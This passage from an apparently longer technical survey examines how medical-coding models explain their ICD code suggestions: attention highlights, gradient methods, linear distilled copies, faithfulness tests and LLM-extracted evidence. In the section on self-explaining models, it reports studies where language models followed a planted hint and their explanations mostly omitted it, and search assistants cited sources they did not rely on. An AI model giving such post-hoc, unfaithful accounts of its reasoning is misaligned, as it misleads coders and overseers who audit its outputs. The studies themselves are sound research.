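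AttInGrad with token masking had an F1 of 44.3 for codes the model correctly suggested and 36.4 for codes it missed. The first figure better reflects the highlights a coder would see. The supervised model's attention scored 45.2 for codes that model correctly suggested.

The "unsupervised" method is trained without coders' marks, but Edin and colleagues used 60 marked records to set how high a token must score before the software highlights it. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on those records. A hospital with no marked records couldn't do this, but it could show a fixed number of tokens instead. The five highest-ranked tokens included 45.5 percent of the tokens coders had marked, almost the same as the 45.3 percent for supervised attention. However, five tokens would be too many for "asthma" and too few for a long phrase.

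Beckh and colleagues took two models from these experiments for their reanalysis, one supervised and one unsupervised with input gradient regularisation. In 74 percent of cases, the two models' evidence fell into the same category, such as an exact match or no match. The supervised model had more exact matches and fewer empty highlights, so Beckh and colleagues recommend paying for marked evidence if a system needs exact matches. Both models missed the relevant tokens in "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which breaks into nine tokens when written in capitals.

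### Commas, retraining and repeated words

Attention often gave high scores to tokens that contain no letters or digits, such as punctuation and line breaks. These made up 32.2 percent of the tokens in the test records but only 5.8 percent of those in the coders' evidence. Training runs with more of these tokens among the top five had lower F1 and comprehensiveness scores. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2, which closed most of the gap with AttInGrad. The same filter raised AttInGrad's F1 from 41.5 to 42.4.

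Edin and colleagues think the encoder stores information from other words in these tokens. If so, the comma in the three-token example could get a high weight because of the word "diabetes" next to it, even though deleting the comma would barely change the prediction.

Training does not control where the encoder puts this information, so the location can differ each time the model is trained. This may explain why the F1 of attention highlights had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs of the standard model, compared with 1.2 for Input×Gradient and 3.2 for AttInGrad. The model's coding F1 varied by only 0.3 points. A hospital that retrains its software could therefore get noticeably worse highlights, and its usual accuracy checks would not detect the change.

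Gradients have their own difficulty with repeated evidence, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show. Attention weights must add up to one, so if the model lowers its raw attention score for one mention of hypertension, the weight moves to the others. Write aⱼ for the raw score at position j, sⱼ for the resulting weight, and gⱼ for how strongly the output z responds to that weight. Then

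∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Suppose two identical mentions each have a weight of 0.5. Their g values are equal, so the gradient is zero for both, although the prediction would change if the model ignored both at once. A token can also affect the output by other routes, so its Input×Gradient score isn't necessarily zero, but it may be too low.

GIM flattens the attention weights when it calculates the gradients. Positions with different content then count for more, and the differences no longer cancel. With two further corrections, GIM gave more faithful highlights than existing gradient methods on tasks such as fact checking and film reviews. It has an obvious use in medical coding because records repeat so much, but the experiments did not include that task.

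### A linear copy of the coding model

Another way to explain a complicated model is distillation, which means training a simpler model to reproduce its predictions. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze applied distillation to DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the codes' titles. They extended the work to two more coding models in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2022).

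The copy is a separate linear formula for each code. It receives a "bag of words", which records the words in the discharge summary but not their order:

log probability of code j ≈ bⱼ + Σ (coefficient of word w for code j) × (value of word w in the record)

The copy learns from the coding model's probabilities rather than from the codes that the hospital assigned, and training favours formulas in which most coefficients are zero. To explain a prediction, the software picks a snippet as CAML does, but uses the copy's coefficients instead of attention weights.

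LIME also fits a linear formula, but it fits a new one for each prediction. The simpler copy uses one formula per code for all patients, so an auditor can read all its coefficients once and know how the copy will handle any record. Making the copy requires only the coding model's predictions, so a hospital could make one for a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well the copy's outputs matched the original's on new records. Kendall's correlation was 0.61 for DR-CAML, so the copy and the original put about 80 percent of pairs of predictions in the same order. A linear model trained on the hospital's codes had a correlation of −0.14 with DR-CAML. The later paper reports 0.54 and 0.65 for the copies of the other two models, HAN and TransICD. (It also gives other correlations for DR-CAML, but the two papers label those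 the opposite way round.)

The copy was much worse at predicting which codes the model would assign. With a threshold of 0.5, its micro-F1 against DR-CAML's decisions was 0.416. For HAN it was 0.454, lower than the 0.511 of the linear model trained without HAN's predictions. The 2021 paper notes that the copy's outputs aren't proper probabilities, so 0.5 may be a poor threshold for it. When used to assign codes itself, the copy of DR-CAML had a micro-F1 of 0.326, compared with 0.536 for the original, so replacing the original with its easily explained copy would make coding much less accurate.

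### How the copy's explanations scored

Wood-Doughty and colleagues rated these explanations with a classifier rather than with a clinician or coder. They trained it on a physician's existing ratings of snippets from CAML and other methods, to predict whether he would find a new snippet informative. In 2021, the classifier labelled 65 of 99 snippets from the copy informative and 48 from DR-CAML, a statistically significant difference. In the 2022 paper, the copy's score fell to 52 and DR-CAML's stayed at 48. Accounting for the classifier's uncertainty gave ranges of 34 to 54 for the copy and 34 to 53 for DR-CAML, which Wood-Doughty and colleagues call essentially indistinguishable.

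The classifier was also a poor substitute for the physician. It predicted his ratings correctly 67.2 percent of the time when its training data included other snippets for the same patient and code, and 60.6 percent of the time when it did not. Kim and colleagues' study, described earlier, did ask professional coders to rate snippets from a linear copy, and Edin and colleagues note that the copy did not improve on attention.

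For the code for a foreign body in the airway, the copy and DR-CAML selected almost the same passage, about a mucus plug found during an airway examination. But for a major depression code, DR-CAML selected a passage containing "suicide attempt" and "depression", while the copy selected one about a psychiatric evaluation of the patient. A coder would find DR-CAML's passage more useful, though neither passage establishes major depression.

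### When the copy agrees for a different reason

The explanation is exact for the simpler copy, because the copy's coefficients fully determine how it calculates a prediction. Its accuracy for the coding model varies from case to case. Wood-Doughty and colleagues accept that no explanation of this kind can be perfectly faithful, and suggest checking that both models make the same prediction before using the copy to explain that prediction.

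Comparing the simpler copy's probabilities with the coding model's would catch some errors. In a bag-of-words copy, "pneumonia" has the same coefficient in "No evidence of pneumonia" as in "Pneumonia confirmed". If the coding model accounts for the negation and the copy doesn't, their probabilities will differ, and the reviewer will know not to use the explanation.

But two models can agree on a code for different reasons. For the diabetes code in the invented record, suppose the copy has a constant of −5.0 and coefficients of 1.5 for "diabetes", 1.4 for "metformin" and 2.0 for "insulin". The total is −0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. This is close to the coding model's 0.92, so the copy passes the check. The word with the largest coefficient in the copy is "insulin". The table lists the copy's predictions alongside the deletions shown earlier for this record.

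| Text given to both models | Coding model | Linear copy |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Sentence 1 only | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Sentences 2, 3 and 4 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The coding model's confidence is nearly as high with either the diabetes sentence or the insulin sentence alone as with both, while the copy needs both sentences to reach a similar level. The copy only adds up scores for individual words, so it can't represent "either is enough", and more training wouldn't remove this difference. A developer could detect the difference by running both models on shortened records, but would have to trust the coding model's output on incomplete records.

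### Whether removal tests are fair

Shanklin and colleagues divide any faithfulness score into choices about how to alter the input, judge the model's response, and combine the results. In the AttInGrad experiments, Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with a mask symbol. They divided the fall in probability by the original probability and counted any rise as zero. They averaged the results over different numbers of highlighted tokens removed or kept, up to 100. Each choice can affect how the supervised model compares with the others.

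The masking matters most for the sufficiency test. MDACE documents average around 2,000 words, so removing 100 tokens leaves most of the record intact. The sufficiency test instead leaves at most 100 tokens among thousands of mask symbols, so a fall in the probability may only reflect how unnatural the masked document is.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats masking as a valid test only if the model was trained on masked text. The token-masking model had trained on records with about 90 percent of the text hidden, while the supervised model had trained on complete records. The difference between their sufficiency scores of 0.18 and 0.42, where lower is better, therefore can't be attributed to the highlights alone. When both models use AttInGrad, the scores are 0.18 and 0.34, so much of the gap remains with the same highlighting method. Masked training doesn't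 fully explain the gap either, because the standard model also trained on complete records and scored 0.22.

The same paper also objects to gradients because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while a reader wants to know what would happen if a whole word were missing. Removal tests measure the effect of deleting a word, but they do so by running the model on unnatural text.

A model's confidence can also distort faithfulness scores. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares two models that look for at-risk heartbeats in heart traces, one using colour-coded traces and the other monochrome ones. Faithfulness scores rose with the predicted probability, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. The colour model's explanations scored higher, but it had also detected many more of the at-risk beats. On the 20 beats that both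 models classified correctly, this advantage disappeared, and the monochrome model scored higher with three of the seven explanation methods.

Dividing by the original probability, as in the coding experiments, removes the simplest form of this problem but gives weight to changes that don't matter. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.80 to 0.40, though a code with a probability of 0.02 would not have been suggested to a coder. Edin and colleagues reported plausibility separately for suggested and missed codes, but did not do the same for faithfulness. A fairer comparison would use only codes that both models suggest.

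### Adjusting for what each model could score

Two models can get different comprehensiveness scores even when the highlights for both are perfect. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that add up four features, all of them present. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing them one by one, most important first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second model scores better because it relies on fewer features.

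Redundant evidence lowers the best possible score further. In another of their examples, the output includes 0.7 if either of two features is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. Removing the features one by one in the best order lowers the output by a total of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and then 1.0, so no explanation can score above 0.6. A coding model that needs only one of several mentions of hypertension behaves similarly.

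The proposed correction rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model of short reviews and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation often changed the order of the models. On a set of news articles, the models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation had a correlation of only 0.25. The order of the explanation methods within a model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 for comprehensiveness.

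In the AttInGrad experiments, this makes comparisons within each model safer than comparisons between models. For the standard model, AttInGrad did better than attention on both faithfulness scores. Input×Gradient had the best sufficiency score of the three methods and the worst comprehensiveness score. The claim that the unsupervised approach was also more faithful than the supervised one is less secure because it compares different models. The AttInGrad paper criticizes two earlier studies for using such scores to compare models, but its own results include the same kind of comparison.

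Normalisation would be slow for hospital records. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, so the method uses a faster search that keeps only the most promising orders. This search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, and the time grows with the square of the length. At that rate, a record of 6,000 tokens, the maximum in the AttInGrad experiments, would take around 23 hours for a single code. Normalisation also does not make the altered documents any more natural, because it measures the limits on the same masked text.

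*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes a gentler test that hides part of each token's embedding, depending on the token's importance, instead of removing whole words. But partly erased words are also absent from a coding model's training data. Other tests avoid deletion but have different weaknesses. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output between the real text and a baseline, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods pass automatically because of how they calculate the scores.

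Training on masked text is a more direct remedy, and the coding experiments suggest that it is practical. Token masking added about two and a half hours to the standard model's eight hours of training, and coding accuracy didn't fall. But the hospital would have to use the masked-trained model for its actual coding, because a removal test on that model can't show what drove a different model's predictions.

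## Evidence written by a language model for codes it did not choose

A hospital can also keep its coding model unchanged and have a second model find the evidence. A language model can do this from a short prompt, without training on marked records. In a March 2026 paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Li and colleagues compared passages found this way with attention highlights.

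### Another set of marked records

They first needed a reference dataset with ICD-10 codes from current records, because MDACE, which professional coders annotated, uses the older MIMIC-III records. They took 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and kept the codes the hospital had assigned. An annotator with a medical degree then marked every word, phrase or sentence that supported each code, including drugs and other indirect evidence. This produced 5,391 evidence spans, with about 36 spans and 15 codes per record. MDACE has 14 spans and 12 codes per record, and its spans are less than half as long.

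The annotator had trained in medicine, not coding, and a coder would reject some of the marks. The evidence for Z79.01 (long-term use of anticoagulants) includes "aspirin" and "Plavix", which belong to a different class of drugs and have their own codes. The evidence for E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications) includes a blood glucose reading of 113. A second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 records, and agreement between the two was 53 percent by token F1 and 32 percent by span F1. Even a very good method would therefore score well below 100 against these marks.

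The annotator found no evidence for 199 of the 2,422 assigned codes, most often the code for former smoking. Li and colleagues mostly blame coding errors, but the hospital's coders could read the whole record, so some of the evidence may have been in another note. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), an automated search found no support in the discharge summary for 20.6 percent of the codes assigned in MIMIC-IV.

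### Terms, attention weights and prompted passages

The simplest of the three sources was an existing dataset in which annotators had linked terms in discharge summaries to SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology. Li and colleagues converted those links to ICD-10 codes, but the resulting code was often only similar to the one the hospital had assigned. In one record, the word "fall" was converted to the code for repeated falls, while the hospital had coded a single fall from slipping or tripping.

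The coding models CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD supplied attention highlights. LAAT works like CAML but processes the text with a recurrent network, while PLM-ICD uses a transformer pretrained on biomedical and clinical text.

For the third source, the researchers gave a language model the record, one code and the code's description, and asked for the spans "related to" that code. Asking about all of a record's codes at once gave incomplete answers, so a record with 15 codes needed 15 prompts. The codes came from the hospital, not the model, and the prompt gave the model no way to answer that the record contained no support for a code. The sentence "No evidence of pneumonia" is related to pneumonia, so the model could return it for a pneumonia code and still follow the instructions.

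The prompt told the model three times to copy the text exactly, but it sometimes changed the wording. Li and colleagues therefore searched the record for the closest match to each passage and scored it as

overlap = shared words / words in the model's passage + shared words / words in the matching text

An exact copy scores 2. If the model returns "diagnosis type 2 diabetes" and the closest text is "diagnosis diabetes", the score is 2/4 + 2/2 = 1.5, which is below the cutoff of 1.7. Google's Gemini 2 Flash, a model from early 2025, processed 122,004 records, and about 94 percent of its passages passed. Although few passages fail, the check is important because a bad match can cover a long stretch of irrelevant text. In one comparison, keeping every match lowered the token F1 from 33 to 14 percent.

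### Removing the most-attended tokens

Li and colleagues tested faithfulness only for the attention highlights. They ran each coding model on its most-attended tokens alone, and then on the record without those tokens. The table gives the percentage of the eight highest-ranked codes that were correct, using 200 tokens and the full MIMIC-IV code set.

| Model | Complete text | Only the 200 tokens | Without the 200 tokens |
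|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 |

PLM-ICD lost only about 10 percent of its precision when it had nothing but the 200 tokens, which made up 11 to 16 percent of the text, depending on the dataset. On the easier task with the 50 most frequent codes, the drop was 25 percent. (The paper's text assigns these two percentages the other way round, but its detailed results show this order.)

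The 25 percent drop is weak evidence about the highlights. On that task, PLM-ICD's precision was 49.7 percent with 200 tokens and still only 52.2 percent with 90 percent of the text, so most of the loss cannot come from the missing words. Its micro-F1 fell much less, from 73.4 on the complete text to 70.1 with 200 tokens. But the 10 percent drop understates the large loss on rare codes, since macro-F1, which weights rare and common codes equally, fell from 19.7 to 6.7.

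Removing the 200 tokens hurt PLM-ICD much less than LAAT. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's earlier training helps it extract what it needs from the remaining text. Discharge summaries repeat so much that a model can make the same prediction without the removed mentions, even if it relied entirely on them when they were present. The test therefore can't show whether PLM-ICD's performance fell less because its attention missed some of the evidence it used or because it makes better use of the remaining text.

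Part of the difference between the models is unrelated to the 200 tokens. After the researchers removed the most-attended 90 percent of the text, PLM-ICD still scored 21.4 percent and LAAT 6.4 percent. PLM-ICD may simply rank common codes first when given little text. The falls in the table are 48 percent of the complete-text score for PLM-ICD and 73 percent for LAAT. As a share of the distance from the complete-text score to the score after the 90 percent removal, they are 69 and 80 percent, which is a much smaller gap. The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen tokens, which would show how much of each fall comes from damaging the text.

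### Agreement with the annotator

The plausibility comparison used the 64 records that also had linked medical terms. The figures are percentages for matching words regardless of position.

| Source of the evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked medical terms | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| CAML's attention | 3.5 | 43.0 | 6.5 |
| LAAT's attention | 3.9 | 50.4 | 7.2 |
| PLM-ICD's attention | 4.8 | 56.4 | 8.8 |
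| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.9 | 72.3 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 24.4 | 62.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 26.7 | 61.9 | 37.3 |

LLaMA-3.3 came close to the best result, and a hospital can run it on its own computers, which is useful where patient data cannot leave the hospital.

Li and colleagues conclude that the attention highlights do not align with human explanations. But PLM-ICD's highlights contained 56 percent of the words the annotator had marked, not far below Gemini 2 Flash's 62 percent. The big difference is in precision, and it depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers took. The paper gives the number as 200 per code. (The figures actually match its results for the top 10 percent of tokens, or about 170 in an average summary; with 200 they would be slightly lower.)

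Suppose the annotator marks "type 2 diabetes" and a method returns 200 different words, including those three. Its recall is perfect, but its precision is 1.5 percent and its F1 is 3 percent. The real annotator marked about 13 tokens per code, so the problem is less extreme, but even a perfect ranking would have given PLM-ICD an F1 of only about 16 percent. In a separate test on the 50 most frequent codes, cutting the number of tokens from 200 to 50 raised PLM-ICD's F1 from 5.6 to 12.2 percent.

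On MDACE, Cheng and colleagues had instead chosen the threshold that gave the best token F1 on a separate set of marked records. EffectiveCAN's threshold was an attention weight of about 0.07. A code's weights add up to one, so at most 14 tokens can exceed that threshold. If the marked evidence were "type 2 diabetes", a method that returned 14 different words including those three would have an F1 of 35 percent. With tuned thresholds, CAML's attention scored 28.5 on MDACE and EffectiveCAN's scored 47.7, compared with 6.5 for CAML here. Much of Gemini's lead could therefore come from its freedom to return a short answer, though the scores don't show that attention beats Gemini, because the records and marks differ.

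For each of the five most frequent codes, Li and colleagues added the annotator's marks from five records to the prompt as examples. Gemini 2 Flash's F1 rose from 32 to 66 percent for hypertension and from 37 to 45 percent for E11.9. But examples can pass on mistakes. Those for Z79.01 include "aspirin" and "Plavix", so a model that follows them may agree better with the annotator and worse with the coding rules.

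### Training on a language model's marks

Gemini's passages cost far less than human marks, so Li and colleagues used them to train two other models. One was PLM-ICD with an extra penalty that pushed its attention towards the passages, much as Cheng and colleagues had done with coders' marks. Coding accuracy barely changed, with a micro-F1 of 73.3 instead of 73.4. The F1 of the highlights rose only from 12.2 to 13.2 after training on more than 83,000 records, whereas Cheng and colleagues had gained nine points with 181 charts. The fixed 50 tokens per code may again have hidden some of the improvement, since a model that concentrates its attention on fewer tokens still has to return 50.

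The other model was a tagger, which labels stretches of text with codes. Li and colleagues trained it on 5,000 records and compared it with a standard PLM-ICD trained on the smaller dataset. The tagger's evidence had a token F1 of 27.0, against 12.0 for PLM-ICD's attention. It also scored higher than Gemini at finding whole spans, 30.6 to 23.0, though Gemini had been told which codes to look for. Li and colleagues think the tagger learned recurring patterns and applied them consistently, whereas Gemini sometimes missed a mention.

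This made the coding less accurate. The macro-F1 fell from 61.1 to 53.5, while the micro-F1 fell only from 68.2 to 67.8, so accuracy dropped most for the rarer of the 50 codes. The tagger found more of the correct codes but also suggested more wrong ones. About 39 of every 100 suggestions were wrong, compared with 32 for PLM-ICD, and a coder would see a highlighted span with each wrong suggestion. The benefit is that the tagger produces the span and the code in the same step, as do systems that derive codes from evidence.

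### A good reason from the wrong model

PLM-ICD made its predictions without Gemini. Like the title search imagined earlier, Gemini can give a coder a good passage to cite without showing what PLM-ICD relied on.

This can hide a fault in the coding model. Suppose a patient received insulin for high potassium, and the only mention of diabetes in the record is "Mother has type 2 diabetes". The coding model suggests E11.9 because of the insulin. The language model, prompted for text related to E11.9, returns the words "type 2 diabetes". A hurried coder may accept the code, while a more careful one rejects it and reports that the software codes family history as the patient's own illness. The developers then try to fix the wrong problem. An attention or gradient highlight on "insulin" would have given them a chance to find the actual fault.

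Researchers could test whether Gemini's passages mattered to PLM-ICD by deleting them from the record and running PLM-ICD again. A large fall in its score would show that PLM-ICD depended on that text, even though Gemini had picked it. Li and colleagues did not run this test, so their paper shows that Gemini's passages are more plausible than the attention highlights, but not whether they are more or less faithful. They also did not repeat the removal tests after training PLM-ICD's attention on Gemini's passages.

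### When the same model gives the code and the reason

A hospital could avoid the mismatch by having one language model both choose the codes and quote its evidence, as GPT-4o does in the system built by Chen and colleagues. But the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that asking a model to explain itself doesn't make the explanation faithful. The explanation is more generated text, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

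*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) reports the closest test on clinical documents. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-terra, read clinical trial protocols, predicted whether each trial would be completed, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. Shen deleted the quoted passages, asked again, and compared the change with the effect of deleting random passages of the same number and length. Deleting the quoted evidence changed DeepSeek's predictions 1.4 times as much as deleting random text, and GPT's 1.2 times as much. DeepSeek returned exactly the same probability for 37 percent of the protocols. The ratios were higher, between 1.8 and 1.9, when the models instead estimated the number of participants. Across the two tasks, 16 to 19 percent of the quotations could not be found in the protocol, even allowing for small differences in wording.

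Trial completion is hard to predict from a protocol, and the two models did only modestly better than chance. A discharge summary usually names the diagnosis, so a quoted diagnosis may well affect a coding model's output more than these quotations affected the trial predictions. But the summary may name the diagnosis several times, in which case deleting one quotation would have less effect.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question. Only 23.3 percent of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21 percent) than for wrong ones (40 percent). Bolla and colleagues interpret this to mean that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. The difference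 would also be explained if the questions answered correctly were easier, since an easy question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis.

Some of the changes may have been random. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, gave its usual answer in only 73 percent of repeated runs on an unchanged question. If its answers varied as much in the removal test, chance could account for nearly all of the 28 percent that changed. MedGemma gave its usual answer in 96 percent of repeated runs, but its answer changed after 23 percent of removals, so the removed concepts clearly had some effect on that model.

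Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from the same exam collection. Blanking out the part of the question behind one reasoning step changed the answer about 10 percent of the time. This test has the same weakness as other one-at-a-time deletions. Another experiment avoided this weakness by adding a line to the question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, the models still chose it in 74 to 85 percent of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time and the other two models' explanations almost never did, so the explanations often left out something that had changed the answer.

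A suggested code could act as a similar hint. If a hospital shows a language model the code "pneumonia", suggested by another model, and asks whether the record supports it, the suggestion may influence the answer without appearing in the stated reasons. None of these studies tested this with medical codes, but the possibility is a reason to have the language model assess the record before it sees the suggested code.

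### Correct citations that the model did not use

Research on search assistants draws the same distinction for citations. These systems retrieve documents, write an answer and cite a source for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation post-rationalised when the model already has the answer and then cites a document that agrees with it. Such a citation can be correct, because the document supports the answer, even though the answer didn't depend on the document.

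Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained further with rewards for correct answers. Two had about the same rate of unfaithful citations as the model they started from, and the third had a slightly higher rate. A developer who rewards a coding model only for correct codes shouldn't expect its quotations to become more faithful.

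Larger models may be better at identifying what their predictions depend on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own prediction would change, which requires this ability. Larger models succeeded more often (the correlation between size and success was 0.87), and their edits overlapped more with the words people had marked. So plausibility and faithfulness can improve together, although a model that can find such an edit on request may still give unfaithful explanations ordinarily.

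*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether existing tests can show which words were reasons for a language model's output. Removing a comma can change the output, so a change after a deletion doesn't prove that the deleted words were a reason. Asking for an explanation can also alter the prediction being explained. Shen's comparison with random deletions addresses much of the first objection but not the second.

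Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identifies the components that influence citations through activation patching, which replaces internal values from one run with values from another. The researchers were then able to add missing citations by manipulating those components. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a review from October 2026, found no clinical study that had intervened on a model's internal representations in this way.

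Shen's simpler test would already work for coding. A researcher could ask a language model for codes and quotations, delete each quotation, and compare the effect with that of deleting a random passage of the same length. Because records repeat information, the researcher should also delete every other mention of the diagnosis. If the model still suggests E11.9 for the invented record after all mentions of diabetes and metformin are deleted, "Insulin started" is the obvious phrase to test next.

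## Systems that pick the evidence first and the code second

Professional coders find a passage in the record and then assign a code from it. Some systems follow the same order. They extract passages of evidence E from the record x, then derive the codes C from those passages:

x → E → C

A classifier such as PLM-ICD assigns codes directly from the record, and any evidence comes afterwards. Picking the evidence first is appealing because the coder would see the passage that produced the code. That is true only if the software can't read the rest of the record when it chooses the code, and in most of these systems it can.

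### LLM-codex scores pairs of sentences and codes

Yang, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach*, built LLM-codex because the language model GPT-4 suggested far too many codes. GPT-4 reads the discharge summary in segments and lists the codes it finds. It then notes which of those codes each sentence supports, so at this point the code is still chosen before the sentence.

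The second stage reverses the order. A small recurrent network, the verifier, reads one sentence together with the code's title and gives the pair two scores, one for "yes" and one for "no". Each sentence j gets a weight based on the larger of its two scores:

wⱼ = exp(max(yesⱼ, noⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(max(yesₖ, noₖ))

LLM-codex takes the sentence with the largest weight. If the sentence's "yes" score is the higher of its two scores and passes a threshold set for that code, the system suggests the code and returns the sentence. Otherwise it drops the code.

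Suppose a record contains "Pneumonia, starting antibiotics", with scores of 2.0 for yes and 0.5 for no, and "Repeat X-ray rules out pneumonia", with 0.3 for yes and 3.0 for no. The sentences' weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the system picks the second and drops the code. If the verifier had instead given the X-ray sentence a "no" score of 1.5, the system would have picked the first sentence, with a weight of 0.62. The coder would then see "Pneumonia, starting antibiotics" and no sign of the later result.

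The verifier learns from the hospital's codes for each record and from the sentences GPT-4 selected. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 MIMIC-III records with the 50 most frequent codes and measured what each step added.

| Step | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 lists codes | 0.233 | 0.792 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4 also links them to sentences | 0.388 | 0.674 | 0.493 |
| The verifier checks the pairs | 0.587 | 0.638 | 0.611 |

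Just asking GPT-4 to find a sentence for each code removed many wrong codes. The best ordinary classifier scored 0.561 when trained on the same 1,000 records as LLM-codex. With all 8,066 training records, LLM-codex did about as well as existing methods, so its advantage was learning from few examples.

To test the sentences, Yang and colleagues used MDACE charts in which professional-fee coders had tried to mark all the evidence. They replaced each marked span with the sentence containing it, which gave 172 sentence-code pairs.

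| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffectiveCAN, trained on coders' marks | 0.408 | 0.806 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4, record in segments | 0.066 | 0.944 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4, whole record | 0.596 | 0.778 | 0.675 |
| LLM-codex | 0.608 | 0.861 | 0.713 |

A system succeeded on a code if it found at least one of the sentences the coders had marked for it. If they had marked diabetes in five places, any one of the five was enough. This measure suits LLM-codex, which returns only one sentence per code, and it is reasonable when a coder needs just one passage to cite. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 with segments did better at finding all the evidence.

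The test was also small. Yang and colleagues don't give the counts behind these scores, but every score fits a total of 36 codes, with LLM-codex finding a matching sentence for 31 and GPT-4, given the whole record, for 28. Multiples, such as 62 and 56 out of 72, would fit too. A difference of three codes is weak evidence that the verifier improves on GPT-4's own choice of sentence.

### Learning codes from short spans

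Span-centric learning, the method in *From Documents to Spans*, trains one language model to write both the evidence and the codes. The researchers reason that a model can learn much of what it needs to know about coding, such as which words distinguish one code from a neighbouring one, from short phrases instead of thousands of complete records.

The researchers first built a library of spans. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, to find a span that directly supported each code in their MIMIC-IV records, with the option of returning "No Evidence Found". They kept the ten most frequent spans for each code and added the code's official description and terms from the ICD-10 index.

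Rare codes had few or no spans, so Llama wrote new ones. It received the code's description and approved spans for neighbouring codes, and changed details such as the side of the body or the cause. A language model then checked whether each span sounded like a clinical note and supported the code, including the details that distinguish the code from others. Llama used the reasons for rejection to replace rejected spans until all of them passed.

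Before this checking, 77 percent of the initial spans and 67 percent of the enlarged library passed the support test. The final figure is 100 percent because the procedure stops only when every span passes. Human evaluation is a better check, and evaluators accepted 96.8 percent of 4,645 final spans as support for the code.

Training had two stages. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run itself, first learned to produce the code from a span alone, using 200,000 spans. It then learned from 248 complete documents: 181 from MDACE and 67 from ACI, a set of outpatient notes. For each document, the model had to write a sequence like this:

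evidence 1, code 1, description 1, evidence 2, code 2, description 2, …

Each training batch combined one document with 15 spans so that the model didn't forget what it had learned in the first stage. Without those spans, micro-F1 on MDACE fell from 57.2 to 43.8 percent.

| Training material | Micro-F1 on MDACE (%) |
|---|---|
| 248 documents, codes only | 36.8 |
| 248 documents, evidence before codes | 43.9 |
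| Plus the initial spans | 48.9 |
| Plus spans written by Llama | 53.7 |
| Plus checking and replacement | 57.2 |

Writing the evidence first added seven points, whereas training attention on coders' marks barely changed the coding in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Their model learned from nearly 48,000 coded records, so the marks may matter more when documents are scarce.

With the full set of about 70,000 codes, the finished model scored 57.2 on MDACE and 67.3 on ACI. PLM-ICD scored nearly as high on MDACE (54.8) but only 21.0 on ACI. The best competitor on ACI was *MedCodER* (Das Baksi, Soba and colleagues), which extracts evidence, retrieves possible codes and reorders them. Running on GPT-5, it scored 62.0 on ACI and 40.0 on MDACE.

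The evidence also agreed fairly well with the coders' marks. The hit rate was 74.5 percent when one shared word counted as a match, and 54.2 percent when the shared words had to make up more than half of the words in the two spans. GPT-5.1 compared the spans by meaning and found matches for 73.9 percent of the coders' evidence. This comparison's F1 of 71.9 implies a precision of about 70 percent, so roughly three in ten of the system's spans matched nothing the coders had marked. The matching prompt lists the spans without their codes, so a correct span attached to the wrong code could apparently still count as a match.

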